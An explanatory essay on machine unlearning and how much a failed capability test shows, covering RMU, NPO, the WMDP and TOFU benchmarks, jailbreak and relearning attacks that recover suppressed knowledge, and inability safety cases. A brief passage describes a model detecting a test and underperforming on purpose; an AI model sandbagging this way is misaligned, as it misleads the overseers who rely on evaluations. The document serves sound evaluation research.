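# Does failing to find a removed capability show that an AI model has lost it?

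## What removing a capability means and how it is tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities. The field began as a response to privacy law. The European Union and California let people demand that companies delete data about them, and a model may have memorised that data. Developers have since tried the same techniques to remove copyrighted books and knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

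Anyone who uses unlearning to remove a capability from a model has to check afterwards whether it worked. A capability test is any procedure meant to reveal whether a model can do or knows something, from a quiz to retraining. A test that finds nothing gives a null result, which can mean either that the capability is gone or that it is still there and the test could not detect it.

### The Harry Potter model

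*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) describes a much-studied early attempt to remove knowledge from a language model. Eldan and Russinovich, both at Microsoft, tried to make Llama 2, a chat model that Meta had released openly, forget the Harry Potter novels.

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that stay the same from one question to the next. This version of Llama 2 has about seven billion of them. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the weights with the output of the layer before it. The resulting intermediate numbers are called activations, and they differ with every input. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the training text. Fine-tuning is further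 training of a finished model, usually on far less text. Training Llama 2 took Meta more than 184,000 hours of processor time, and Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning took about one hour.

"Who's Harry Potter?" describes fine-tuning Llama 2 to predict, at each point in the Harry Potter novels, what a model that had never read them would have predicted. Simply penalizing the model for predicting the novels' actual next word did not work well. For example, the novels continue the line "Hello. My name is" with "Harry", and penalizing that prediction mostly damages the model's grasp of how people introduce themselves.

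They estimated those generic predictions in two ways and combined them. One was to train a copy of the model even further on the books and see which tokens gained. If $v$ is the list of scores that a model gives to all possible next tokens, then

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{original}}),$$

where the ReLU function keeps increases and sets decreases to zero, so that only tokens favoured by the Potter-soaked copy lose score. The other was a dictionary of about 1,500 names and expressions from the novels, compiled by OpenAI's GPT-4, with a bland substitute for each ("Skyball" for "Quidditch"). Running the translated text through the original model gave predictions free of the original names. After roughly 150 steps of fine-tuning, the model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon".

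The model did well on its makers' tests. On 300 prompts meant to draw out knowledge of the novels, its familiarity score, based on GPT-4's grading of its completions, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Its scores on common benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge fell by a couple of points at most. Eldan and Russinovich reported some leaks, such as the model still listing Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. They also warned that their tests might miss more adversarial ways of extracting the knowledge, and released the model so that outsiders could try.

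Outside researchers tested the unlearned model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024). They confirmed that it was much less familiar with the books than Llama 2, by 77% on their measure. But it did slightly better than the original on short-answer trivia, and the two models scored nearly the same on questions with two options. For the easy questions, a simple classifier could identify the correct answer from the unlearned model's activations as accurately as from the original's. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the whole text, brought familiarity close to the original level, although this fine-tuning also teaches the model some of what the test measures.

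Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity score favoured the method, because a model scores high by producing text full of Potter terms, which the fine-tuning had trained it to avoid. Other, less systematic evidence supports this suspicion. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples of questions in Russian that the fine-tuned model answered readily, identifying Snape as a teacher at a school of magic. However, when Lynch and colleagues scored translated prompts in bulk, they found the fine-tuned model still weaker than Llama 2 in Russian and Spanish, though Llama 2 itself did badly in those languages. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, point out that a measure of memorisation, based on how short a prompt can make the model reproduce a given text, was unchanged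 for Harry Potter material.

### What counts as success

The forget set is the material a model should lose, and the retain set is the material it should keep. The original model is the model before unlearning. In the Potter case, the forget set was the novels plus about a million tokens of synthetic discussion of them, and the original model was Llama 2.

The fourth item is the never-trained reference, a comparable model trained without the forget set, which is the natural standard for success. Papers also call it the retain model, the retrained model or the oracle. Building one is the surest way to unlearn, but for a large model it costs about as much as the original training, so researchers look for shortcuts. Nobody had a reference for the Harry Potter experiment, because building it would have meant repeating Meta's entire training run without the novels or any web page that discusses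 them. Researchers could therefore say that the unlearned model matched Llama 2 at trivia, but not what a Llama never trained on Harry Potter would have scored.

### Three ways to unlearn

Gradient ascent is the backwards training that Eldan and Russinovich rejected, and many methods still build on it. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set. As the probability approaches zero, the loss grows without limit, and training pushes on an example the model already fails about as hard as on one it has not yet unlearned. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general usefulness drops quickly to zero and it starts to output gibberish.

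Their remedy, known as NPO, keeps the direction of the push and bounds it. For each answer in the forget set, let $r$ be the probability that the model being changed gives to it, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it. The NPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}$ means the average over the forget set. At the start $r$ is 1. As unlearning proceeds it falls towards 0, the logarithm approaches $\log 1 = 0$, and the push on that example dies away. The constant $\beta$ sets how soon this happens; as it shrinks to zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. In practice people usually add a second term that rewards good predictions on the retain set.

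Both methods act on the model's outputs. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on its activations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it with a loss of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{orig}}(t)\|^2.$$

Here $M(t)$ stands for the activations at one chosen layer when the model processes token $t$. Before training, the developer draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ and fixes a large scale $c$. The first term, the forget loss, is small only if every token of forget text produces activations near the single point $c\mathbf{u}$. The second term, the retain loss, penalises any drift from the original model's activations on harmless text. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two. Li and colleagues found it was enough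 to alter the chosen layer and the two before it.

An example in *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) shows why this should stop the model from answering. Suppose a model is meant to forget that someone's father was a florist and their mother a game developer. If RMU succeeds completely, the layers above the chosen one receive the same vector whether the text is about the father or the mother. Those layers therefore can't distinguish the parents, so the model must give both the same occupation, or none.

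Another family of methods trains the model to refuse or to claim not to know. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) lists it alongside the NPO and RMU types. Many newer methods exist, but *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) still used gradient ascent, NPO and RMU as representative methods.

### Two standard benchmarks

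The WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark came out together with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, written by experts, on biology, computer security and chemistry. Publishing real weapons knowledge would have defeated the purpose, so the questions use stand-ins for it, namely its precursors, its components and closely related knowledge. The compilers also removed anything too sensitive. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

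Li and colleagues used RMU to lower the score of Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on computer security. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects that is the usual check on retained knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. That average hides large drops on the parts of MMLU closest to the forget set, such as virology.

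*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), avoids the problem of the missing reference by using invented subject matter. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Developers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because nothing about these people was in the earlier training data, developers need little compute to produce a reference model that was never trained on the authors to be forgotten. They fine-tune the same starting model on the other authors only.

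Maini and colleagues compare the models using the truth ratio, which is the average probability a model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. They compute this ratio for every question in the forget set, once for the unlearned model and once for the reference, and then test whether the two sets of values could come from the same distribution. The resulting p-value is the "forget quality", and a value above 0.05 counts as a pass. A pass on TOFU is therefore itself a null result, because it means the statistical test failed to find a difference. The test is more likely to miss a difference when there are few questions, and the smallest forget set has 40.

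Even so, the early methods did badly. None of the four that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 on the smallest forget set, and the models that passed on the larger sets had become unusable. NPO did much better a few months later, with reasonable results even when forgetting half of the authors.

The two benchmarks set different standards for absence. TOFU compares the model with a real one that never learned the facts, while WMDP compares its accuracy with 25%, the score expected from a model that knows nothing useful for answering the questions. A model trained without the hazardous texts might well score higher, because knowing general biology is enough to rule out some wrong options. Both benchmarks are still widely used. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed, and *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) treats accuracy on WMDP and MMLU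 as the standard pair of measures before adding harder ones.

### Four kinds of capability test

Plain questions need the least access. Anyone who can type to a model can ask them, and both benchmarks consist of them.

Next, the tester tries adversarial prompts, such as rewording or translating the question, supplying some context, or using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability, whether by prompting, examples or training. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* measures it by trying a varied set of jailbreaks and keeping the highest accuracy that any of them reaches. Some attacks, such as the GCG algorithm, require the model's weights because they use its gradients to search for an effective string of tokens, but anybody can type in the string afterwards.

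To read a model's activations, a tester must either run the model on their own machine or have the developer's cooperation. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the activations. Li and colleagues trained one to pick the correct option on half of the WMDP biology and security questions, then tested it on the other half. It scored near chance, which is part of their case that RMU does more than hide knowledge.

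The last kind of test changes the weights. In a relearning test, the tester briefly retrains the unlearned model and measures whether the lost knowledge returns, and how fast. The training text may come from the forget set, as with the Potter sentences, or from material that should contain none of the forgotten facts. With the second kind of text, it is harder to argue that the retraining simply taught the model the facts again. The tester normally needs full access to the model, but some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, which changes the weights without letting customers see them.

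### Removal and suppression

Removing a capability means that the weights no longer hold the information or computation it needs. If the capability is only suppressed, the weights still hold these, but something stops them from reaching the output.

Suppression can be quite crude. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) put a guardrail around Llama 2 and left its weights unchanged. When asked about the device that let Hermione travel back in time, the model described itself blinking innocently and said it had never heard of such a thing. It added that it had no access to any books, though the question had not mentioned a book. This response counted as correct unlearning under the measure used.

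RMU is harder to classify. It alters three layers and leaves in place whatever the others contribute to answering a virology question. Li and colleagues themselves say that for this reason RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

A score on test questions cannot show whether a fact is missing from a model's weights or is present but scrambled before it reaches the output, because the score depends only on what comes out of the last layer. A model whose weights never held the fact has to guess, and so does a model that holds the fact but scrambles it in a late layer. On a four-option test, both score near 25%.

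Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, deliberately created both situations. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then applied NPO only to the upper layers. The lower layers were unchanged, so they still held whatever they had encoded about the cities. For comparison, he trained reference models without any data on the people to be forgotten. He then measured how well answers about those people distinguish a suppressed model from a reference, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The result was between 0.51 and 0.58 for both the original and reworded questions. The answers therefore barely distinguished the models, even in a clean case with tiny models and one-word facts.

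## How much evidence a failed test gives

Bayes' rule puts a number on how much a null result reveals, which in Kaleem's experiment was almost nothing. Let "gone" be the hypothesis that unlearning has removed a capability, and "present" the hypothesis that it has not, whether or not the capability is suppressed. After a null result,

$$\frac{P(\text{gone}\mid\text{null})}{P(\text{present}\mid\text{null})} = \frac{P(\text{null}\mid\text{gone})}{P(\text{null}\mid\text{present})}\times\frac{P(\text{gone})}{P(\text{present})}.$$

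The last fraction is the prior odds, which express the tester's belief before the test. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which measures the weight of the evidence. A test's sensitivity $s$ is the probability that it finds a capability that is present, so $P(\text{null}\mid\text{present})$ is $1-s$. If the test never gives a false alarm, $P(\text{null}\mid\text{gone})$ is 1, and a null result multiplies the odds that the capability is gone by $1/(1-s)$.

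If a tester starts with even odds that the capability is gone, a null result from a test with sensitivity 0.9 raises the probability that it is gone to 91%. With sensitivity 0.3, the probability rises only to 59%. The result also depends on the starting odds. A tester who has watched many unlearning methods fail might start at nine to one that the capability is still there, and a null result from the more sensitive test would then raise the probability that it is gone to only 53%.

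The assumption of no false alarms is a simplification, and a bad one for some tests. A relearning test gives a false alarm if the retraining itself teaches the model the facts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through the consequences for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Interpreting a failed attack requires knowing how often the attack succeeds on models without the problem, as well as on models with it. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time on models with the problem. If it succeeds on 10% of models without the problem, a failure is nine times as likely when the problem is absent as when it is present. If it succeeds on 85% of them, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely, and at 90% a failure is no evidence at all.

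### The fishing net and the severe test

In 1939 the astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who casts a net into the sea, examines the catch and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. An onlooker objects that many smaller ones slip through the mesh. The scientist dismisses the objection because he considers anything his net can't catch to be outside his science.

The philosopher Elliott Sober discusses a fishing net in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). If small creatures always slip through the net, the catch will contain none of them whether or not the sea has any. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the catch is no evidence either way. Likewise, a failed quiz is no evidence that a model has lost a fact if a model that still had it would always scramble it before the last layer.

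Sober argues that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong if taken literally, and that a charitable reading is that absence of evidence is typically not *much* evidence of absence. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, prefers to read the slogan as meaning that such evidence is typically not objective, because the likelihoods behind it have no objective basis. Both readings fit capability tests. Until someone tries a test on models whose contents they know, as some researchers now have, its sensitivity is a matter of opinion, and so is how much evidence its null results give.

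The philosopher Deborah Mayo arrives at a similar rule without using prior odds. In *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (2004), she writes that a result is a good indication that an error is absent if the test would very probably have detected the error had it been present, but did not. She calls such a test severe. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it and would probably have agreed less well if it were false. A null result always agrees with the hypothesis that the capability is gone, so it meets the first condition. Meeting the second requires a test with high sensitivity.

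A likelihood ratio compares only two hypotheses, and there may be others. This is one reason not to report the ratio alone, and Mayo (2025) develops it at length in *Severe Testing*. For example, a single white swan is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it hardly tests the figure of 90%.

The same mistake is easy to make with unlearning, because "present" covers both knowledge that a model would readily state and knowledge that it suppresses. Suppose a quiz detects readily stated knowledge 95% of the time and suppressed knowledge 5% of the time. A tester who starts at even odds and compares "gone" only with readily stated knowledge will be 95% confident of absence if the quiz finds nothing. If the tester instead splits the prior probability of "present" equally between the two kinds, the same result gives 67% confidence. Nearly all of the remaining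 third is the probability that the knowledge is suppressed, which the quiz would rarely detect.

### Ten tests with one blind spot

Testers usually use more than one procedure. If ten tests each have sensitivity 0.3 and their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss a capability is $0.7^{10}$, or about 2.8%. Starting from even odds, ten null results then raise the probability that the capability is absent to 97%, more than a null result from one test with sensitivity 0.9 would. But if all ten tests work in the same 30% of cases and fail in the same 70%, then once the first finds nothing, the other nine will find nothing either, and the probability of absence stays at 59%.

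Real sets of tests fall in between. Let $b$ be the probability that a capability, if present, lies in a blind spot common to all the tests. Starting from even odds, null results from these tests can't raise the probability of absence above $1/(1+b)$, however many there are. If $b$ is 20%, the ceiling is 83%, and null results from ten tests of sensitivity 0.3 already bring the probability within a percentage point of it. An eleventh test of the same kind would add almost nothing, but even a mediocre test of a different kind could help.

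Evidence from different tests is likely to overlap because reworded questions, translated questions and jailbreaks, though very different as prompts, all rely on the output of the last layer. Kaur describes a more extreme case, in which a model infers that it is being tested and adopts a single policy of underperforming. The model's real abilities can then affect the results only through that policy. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, all the tests together cannot provide more information about those abilities than the policy lets through.

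In practice, it is hard even to estimate the overlap. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, in which Google DeepMind argued that its models lacked the ability to scheme, or work covertly against their developers. Two reviewers tried to weigh the evidence using confirmation theory, which formalises how far an observation supports a hypothesis. They found the exercise valuable but could not use its output directly, because the likelihoods were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The review instead used verbal grades such as "moderate confirmation". Calculations like those above are probably more useful for deciding which test to run next than for grading a finished set of tests.

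### How many tries

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can answer a question harmlessly many times and then leak what it was supposed to have lost. If each try leaks with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one leak in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model shows a supposedly removed capability in 0.1% of tries, the capability has a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 100 tries and is practically certain to appear in 10,000. A tester who stops at 100 will probably miss a capability that users of a popular model will eventually see.

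The same formula gives an upper limit on the leak rate. If the rate were 1%, 300 tries would have a 95% chance of producing at least one leak. A tester who sees none in 300 can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Drug researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three: if none of $n$ patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its rate is $3/n$. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators require it. But *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* considers how thorough the detection methods were as well as the number of patients. Even a trial of 30,000 people could easily miss mild liver damage if nobody took blood samples.

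*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) applies the exact form of this bound to unlearning. The researchers sample $n$ answers to a prompt and count the leaks, $S$. Their upper limit on the probability of a leak is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $S+1$ and $n-S$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of error. With no leaks, the limit is $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, which is 0.99% for 300 answers and $\alpha=0.05$.

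Critics objected that evaluators relied on greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Under greedy decoding, asking the same question 300 times gives the same answer every time, so it provides no more evidence than asking once. *Leak@k* (2025), which measures how leaks accumulate over repeated samples, still describes greedy decoding as the usual practice.

The bound also requires a count of independent tries, which some published figures lack. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines near-zero results from several AI companies. An OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's figure used the number of tasks as its denominator, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used as $n$ in the formula without further assumptions. A reported "0%" with no denominator or rounding rule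 does not necessarily mean that no events occurred.

A feasible number of tries may give little evidence about rare behaviours. Kaur considers a test in which none of 520 prompts draws a harmful response, 520 being the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. This result is only 1.3 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, so it would raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to just 56%. Kaur still sees a use for benchmarks when harm is more common. For a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5%.

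A limit on the leak rate is still not evidence that the model is incapable of leaking. A capable model that leaks once in a billion tries will pass almost any quiz, so a pass barely distinguishes it from an incapable one. Eliciting the capability in a way that testers can reproduce is much more informative. If a test always succeeds on a capable model and has a 1% chance of succeeding spuriously on an incapable one, one success favours "present" by a hundred to one.

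Testers can get more evidence from the same prompts by looking at probabilities as well as answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each query, even if the answer it gave was harmless. They then used the ten highest probabilities to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The models were from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 families, which are now old. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so it can't forecast the risk from an attacker with a new kind of prompt.

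### Tests that helped to choose the model

All these calculations treat a test's sensitivity as fixed. But a developer removing a capability from a model usually monitors a test score during the process and keeps the version that scores lowest.

Suppose a quiz detects the knowledge in 90% of ordinary models that have it. A developer tries twenty unlearning settings, all of which only suppress the knowledge, and releases a model in which the quiz finds nothing. If the quiz misses each suppressed model independently at the same 10% rate, the chance that it misses at least one of the twenty is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. The whole procedure therefore has a sensitivity of only 12%, and the released model's clean result raises the probability that the knowledge is gone from 50% to just 53%.

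Training directly against the test can be worse, because the developer no longer depends on chance to get a failed test. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way lowers the score, and the score doesn't favour removing the knowledge over suppressing it. The test's sensitivity on ordinary models then doesn't show how sensitive it is on the trained model. Lynch and colleagues had this worry about the Harry Potter familiarity score, and it also applies to some internal tests. RMU deliberately scrambles activations, so a linear probe's failure on the layers RMU changed is weaker evidence of lost knowledge than the same failure on a model not trained this way.

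Mayo calls such cases biasing selection effects, in which someone has chosen the data, the hypothesis or the test criterion in a way that makes the test less severe or its severity impossible to assess. Her other objection to relying on likelihood ratios is that, once the data and the two hypotheses are fixed, the ratio is the same whether the released model was the first attempt or the best of twenty. The Bayesians she is answering, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, accept that on their view a test's severity makes no difference to the evidence once the result is known.

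For unlearning, the two sides can reach similar conclusions. A Bayesian can define the evidence as "the best of twenty attempts passed" and calculate its probability if every attempt left the knowledge in place, which gives the 53% above. This is difficult in practice because an outsider has to know about the other nineteen attempts. A new test that wasn't used to train or choose the model avoids this problem, unless it misses the same remaining knowledge as the tests that were.

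### What an evaluator can observe

A test's result also depends on what the evaluator records about the model. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, ask how many different deletions an evaluator can tell apart using a limited set of measurements. They retrain models from scratch without a chosen training example, so the deletion is certain to be real and any failure to detect it is due to the evaluation.

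In their setup there are $n$ examples that someone might ask to delete. The evaluator condenses measurements from before and after a deletion into a list of $d$ numbers, and computes a score for each example as a weighted sum of that list. The score should be at least $a$ when its own example is gone, and no larger than $b$ in size when a different one is. With $\rho=b/a$, the theorem is

$$d \;\ge\; r \;\ge\; \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho^2},$$

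where $r$ is the rank, the number of independent directions in which the lists vary.

To see why, we can arrange the scores in an $n\times n$ table, with a row for each deletion and a column for each score. Every entry comes from the same $d$ numbers, so the table's rank is at most $r$. Scaling each column to make its diagonal entry 1 leaves every other entry no larger than $\rho$. A table with ones on the diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere is close to the identity matrix, so it cannot have a very low rank.

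If other deletions must not change the scores at all, the evaluator needs as many dimensions as there are examples. With a tolerance $\rho$ of 10%, it needs at least 73 dimensions for 256 examples. This lower bound levels off at $1/\rho^2$ as the number of examples $n$ grows, but Luo and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed tolerance below one half, the number of dimensions needed keeps growing at least in proportion to $\log n$.

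The inequality holds for any subset of examples whose scores meet the condition, so it also limits the share of examples that an evaluator can handle. With 30 dimensions and a 10% tolerance, at most 42 of the 256 examples can meet the condition. These limits on the size of scores don't translate directly into detection rates. They also cover only scores that are linear in the shared list, although the evaluator may compute the list in any way.

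In one experiment, Luo and colleagues trained small models on all 256 combinations of 16 colours and 16 shapes, then retrained them without each combination in turn. They counted a deletion as detectable if the evaluator flagged it at least 90% of the time, with at most 5% false alarms under any other deletion. An evaluator that counted combinations in 1,020 sampled outputs could detect all 256 deletions, but one that counted colours and shapes separately in the same outputs could detect none. Removing the red circle has the same effect on the colour counts as removing the red triangle, and more elaborate formulas applied to the separate counts did no better.

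A milder version of this appeared in an experiment that trained 502 models on photographs of pets and aircraft. For 7.8% of the targets, the evaluator detected the deletion only when it looked at activations beyond the directions that the classifier's output layer used. When it used 36 dimensions, it missed the removal of one photograph of a cocker spaniel, but it detected the removal when it used 256. With 384 or more, false alarms for that photograph exceeded the 5% limit. Each such case rests on a single retrained model, so it shows that a blind spot can exist but doesn't give a reliable detection rate.

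Only part of this carries over to capabilities. A miss here means overlooking a deletion that happened, whereas someone testing for dangerous knowledge is more worried about overlooking knowledge that remains. The same algebra would still apply to a tester trying to work out which of many facts had survived. But a tester who cares about a single capability needs only one good score, and one dimension may be enough for that. Capabilities also differ from training examples because many texts can teach the same capability. A model retrained without one virology paper will probably answer virology questions as well as before, even though the deletion was perfect.

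The results on partial deletion are the most relevant to capabilities. Luo and colleagues considered requests to delete two records out of 16. When they compared a complete deletion only with deletions of two unrelated records, they could keep the score's largest response to the unrelated deletions down to 14% of its response to the complete one. When they also included deletions of just one of the two requested records, the lowest figure they could achieve was 43%. A score that tracks only one record seems reliable until someone tests it on a partial deletion. A dangerous ability usually draws on many facts, so a test built around a few of them can find nothing while the model still has the rest.

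## The view that a capability no one can draw out is gone for practical purposes

On this view, a capability is something a system does under stated conditions. It is gone for practical purposes when nobody with a given kind of access, making a given amount of effort, can get the system to do it. A company that offers a model only through its own website, for example, may not need to know whether unlearning removed dangerous virology knowledge from the weights or only suppressed it. Its customers can only type text and get text back, so if nothing they could feasibly type brings out that knowledge, the model is no help to an attacker.

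Several recent papers define capability by behaviour in this way. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if average performance over many questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a minimum probability of success within a fixed amount of computation, which excludes lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) adds that one failed question does not show that a capability is missing, because the wording may be ambiguous or the grading software may have misread the answer.

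### Succeeding if it tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a detailed behavioural account. They propose that a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Philosophers have analysed human abilities in a similar way since the early twentieth century.

The condition about trying is needed because both failures and successes can mislead. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and still has that ability when he makes mistakes in a badly lit room. For a language model, the prompt, the way of sampling tokens and the software around the model matter in the same way as the lighting. Harding and Sharadin call these background conditions. A correct answer can mislead too, since a model told to output 57 whatever the question will get 23 + 34 right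 without adding anything.

An output counts as "trying" to do a task if the task best explains the output, so trying doesn't require a mind. In Harding and Sharadin's test for this, the output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, but not when the evaluator changes something irrelevant, such as writing "plus" instead of the plus sign. The model that always outputs 57 fails the first half of the test.

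By the full definition, a model can do a task if its attempts reliably succeed across a range of questions under some set of background conditions. To apply it, an evaluator gives the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that are not attempts, and looks for a set under which the rest reliably succeed. If no such set exists, the model lacks the ability.

An evaluator can try only some of the possible conditions, so a null result never quite establishes that no condition would draw the capability out. The behavioural view makes this problem smaller by limiting which conditions count. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a generic ability from one specific to a deployment. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its generic ability, but the model and filter together would lack the deployment-specific one. Users of a chatbot on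 a website can usually vary only the prompt. Someone who calls a capability "gone for practical purposes" is making a claim about this deployment-specific ability.

The account is hard to apply to unlearned models. A model that produces gibberish whenever virology comes up is not attempting to answer, so the evaluator has to discard its outputs and has nothing to judge. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions, and suggest that evaluators may then need to examine its internal states.

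Harding and Sharadin also raise a problem case. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, which makes harmful attempts rarer but, they argue, mostly leaves the underlying abilities intact. Suppose such training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. It seems natural to say that the model has lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One possible repair is to require that the attempt be practically available to the model, which they measure by the probability of the outputs that would count as an attempt. With that requirement, perfectly suppressing an ability is equivalent to removing it, as the behavioural view holds.

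Fine-tuning falls outside the definition because Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a different model. But they accept that if very little training produces an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. They suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

### The 2024 case for RMU

Li and colleagues argued for RMU on behavioural grounds. They considered an attacker who reaches the model through an API, an interface for sending text to a model on a company's computers. This attacker sees the output and the scores of possible next tokens, but not the activations.

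Li and colleagues' main evidence was the drop in WMDP scores, which also appeared in models larger than Zephyr. RMU lowered Yi-34B's biology score from 75.3% to 30.7% and its computer security score from 49.7% to 29.0%. Mixtral-8x7B fell from 74.8% to 34.0% in biology and from 52.0% to 30.8% in computer security. Neither model lost more than two points on MMLU. Of the three rival methods tried on Zephyr, the most effective on biology lowered that score to 43.8% and the MMLU score by seven points.

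A model might do badly on the published questions and still answer others. Li and colleagues checked this with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU.

Their test of adversarial prompts was much smaller. They took one biology question and one computer security question, reworded each so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer, and used the GCG algorithm to try to get an answer anyway. GCG succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one processor. But this result comes from two questions and one algorithm. If GCG could get the unlearned model to answer half of all such questions, it would still fail on both of two such questions chosen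 at random a quarter of the time.

Li and colleagues also ran linear probes, which the behavioural view doesn't require and an API customer can't use. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer.

Li and colleagues also reported that when they fine-tuned an unlearned model on texts about computer security, its WMDP score in that subject recovered. They said their threat model did not cover this, because a company that hosts a model can apply unlearning last, just before customers use it. If customers can fine-tune their own copies, the company would have to repeat the unlearning on each one. For models whose weights anyone can download, Li and colleagues conceded that attackers can trivially put the knowledge back. Later, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* described recovering much of the hazardous knowledge with a simple change to the activations, which an API customer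 can't make. Both results are strong evidence against the claim that RMU removes knowledge, but they don't refute the narrower claim about API customers.

### How developers argue that a model is incapable

The same reasoning appears in safety cases as the inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a developer making this argument claims the risk is acceptable because the system lacks the ability to do serious harm, even if it tries. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could make this argument about cyberattacks.

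The developer starts with a risk model, made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In an example from Goemans and colleagues, a technical person who is not a security expert uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the system can't raise this person to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the easiest risk models, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

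A developer can't test a model by letting it attack a real power grid, so it uses proxy tasks instead. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a computer system. One set of challenges tests whether the model can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. To decide what score would be worrying, the developer ideally measures how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges with only a search engine. The developer must also argue that a model that fails the proxy tasks would fail in the real world. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on, and they suggest having outsiders review the choice.

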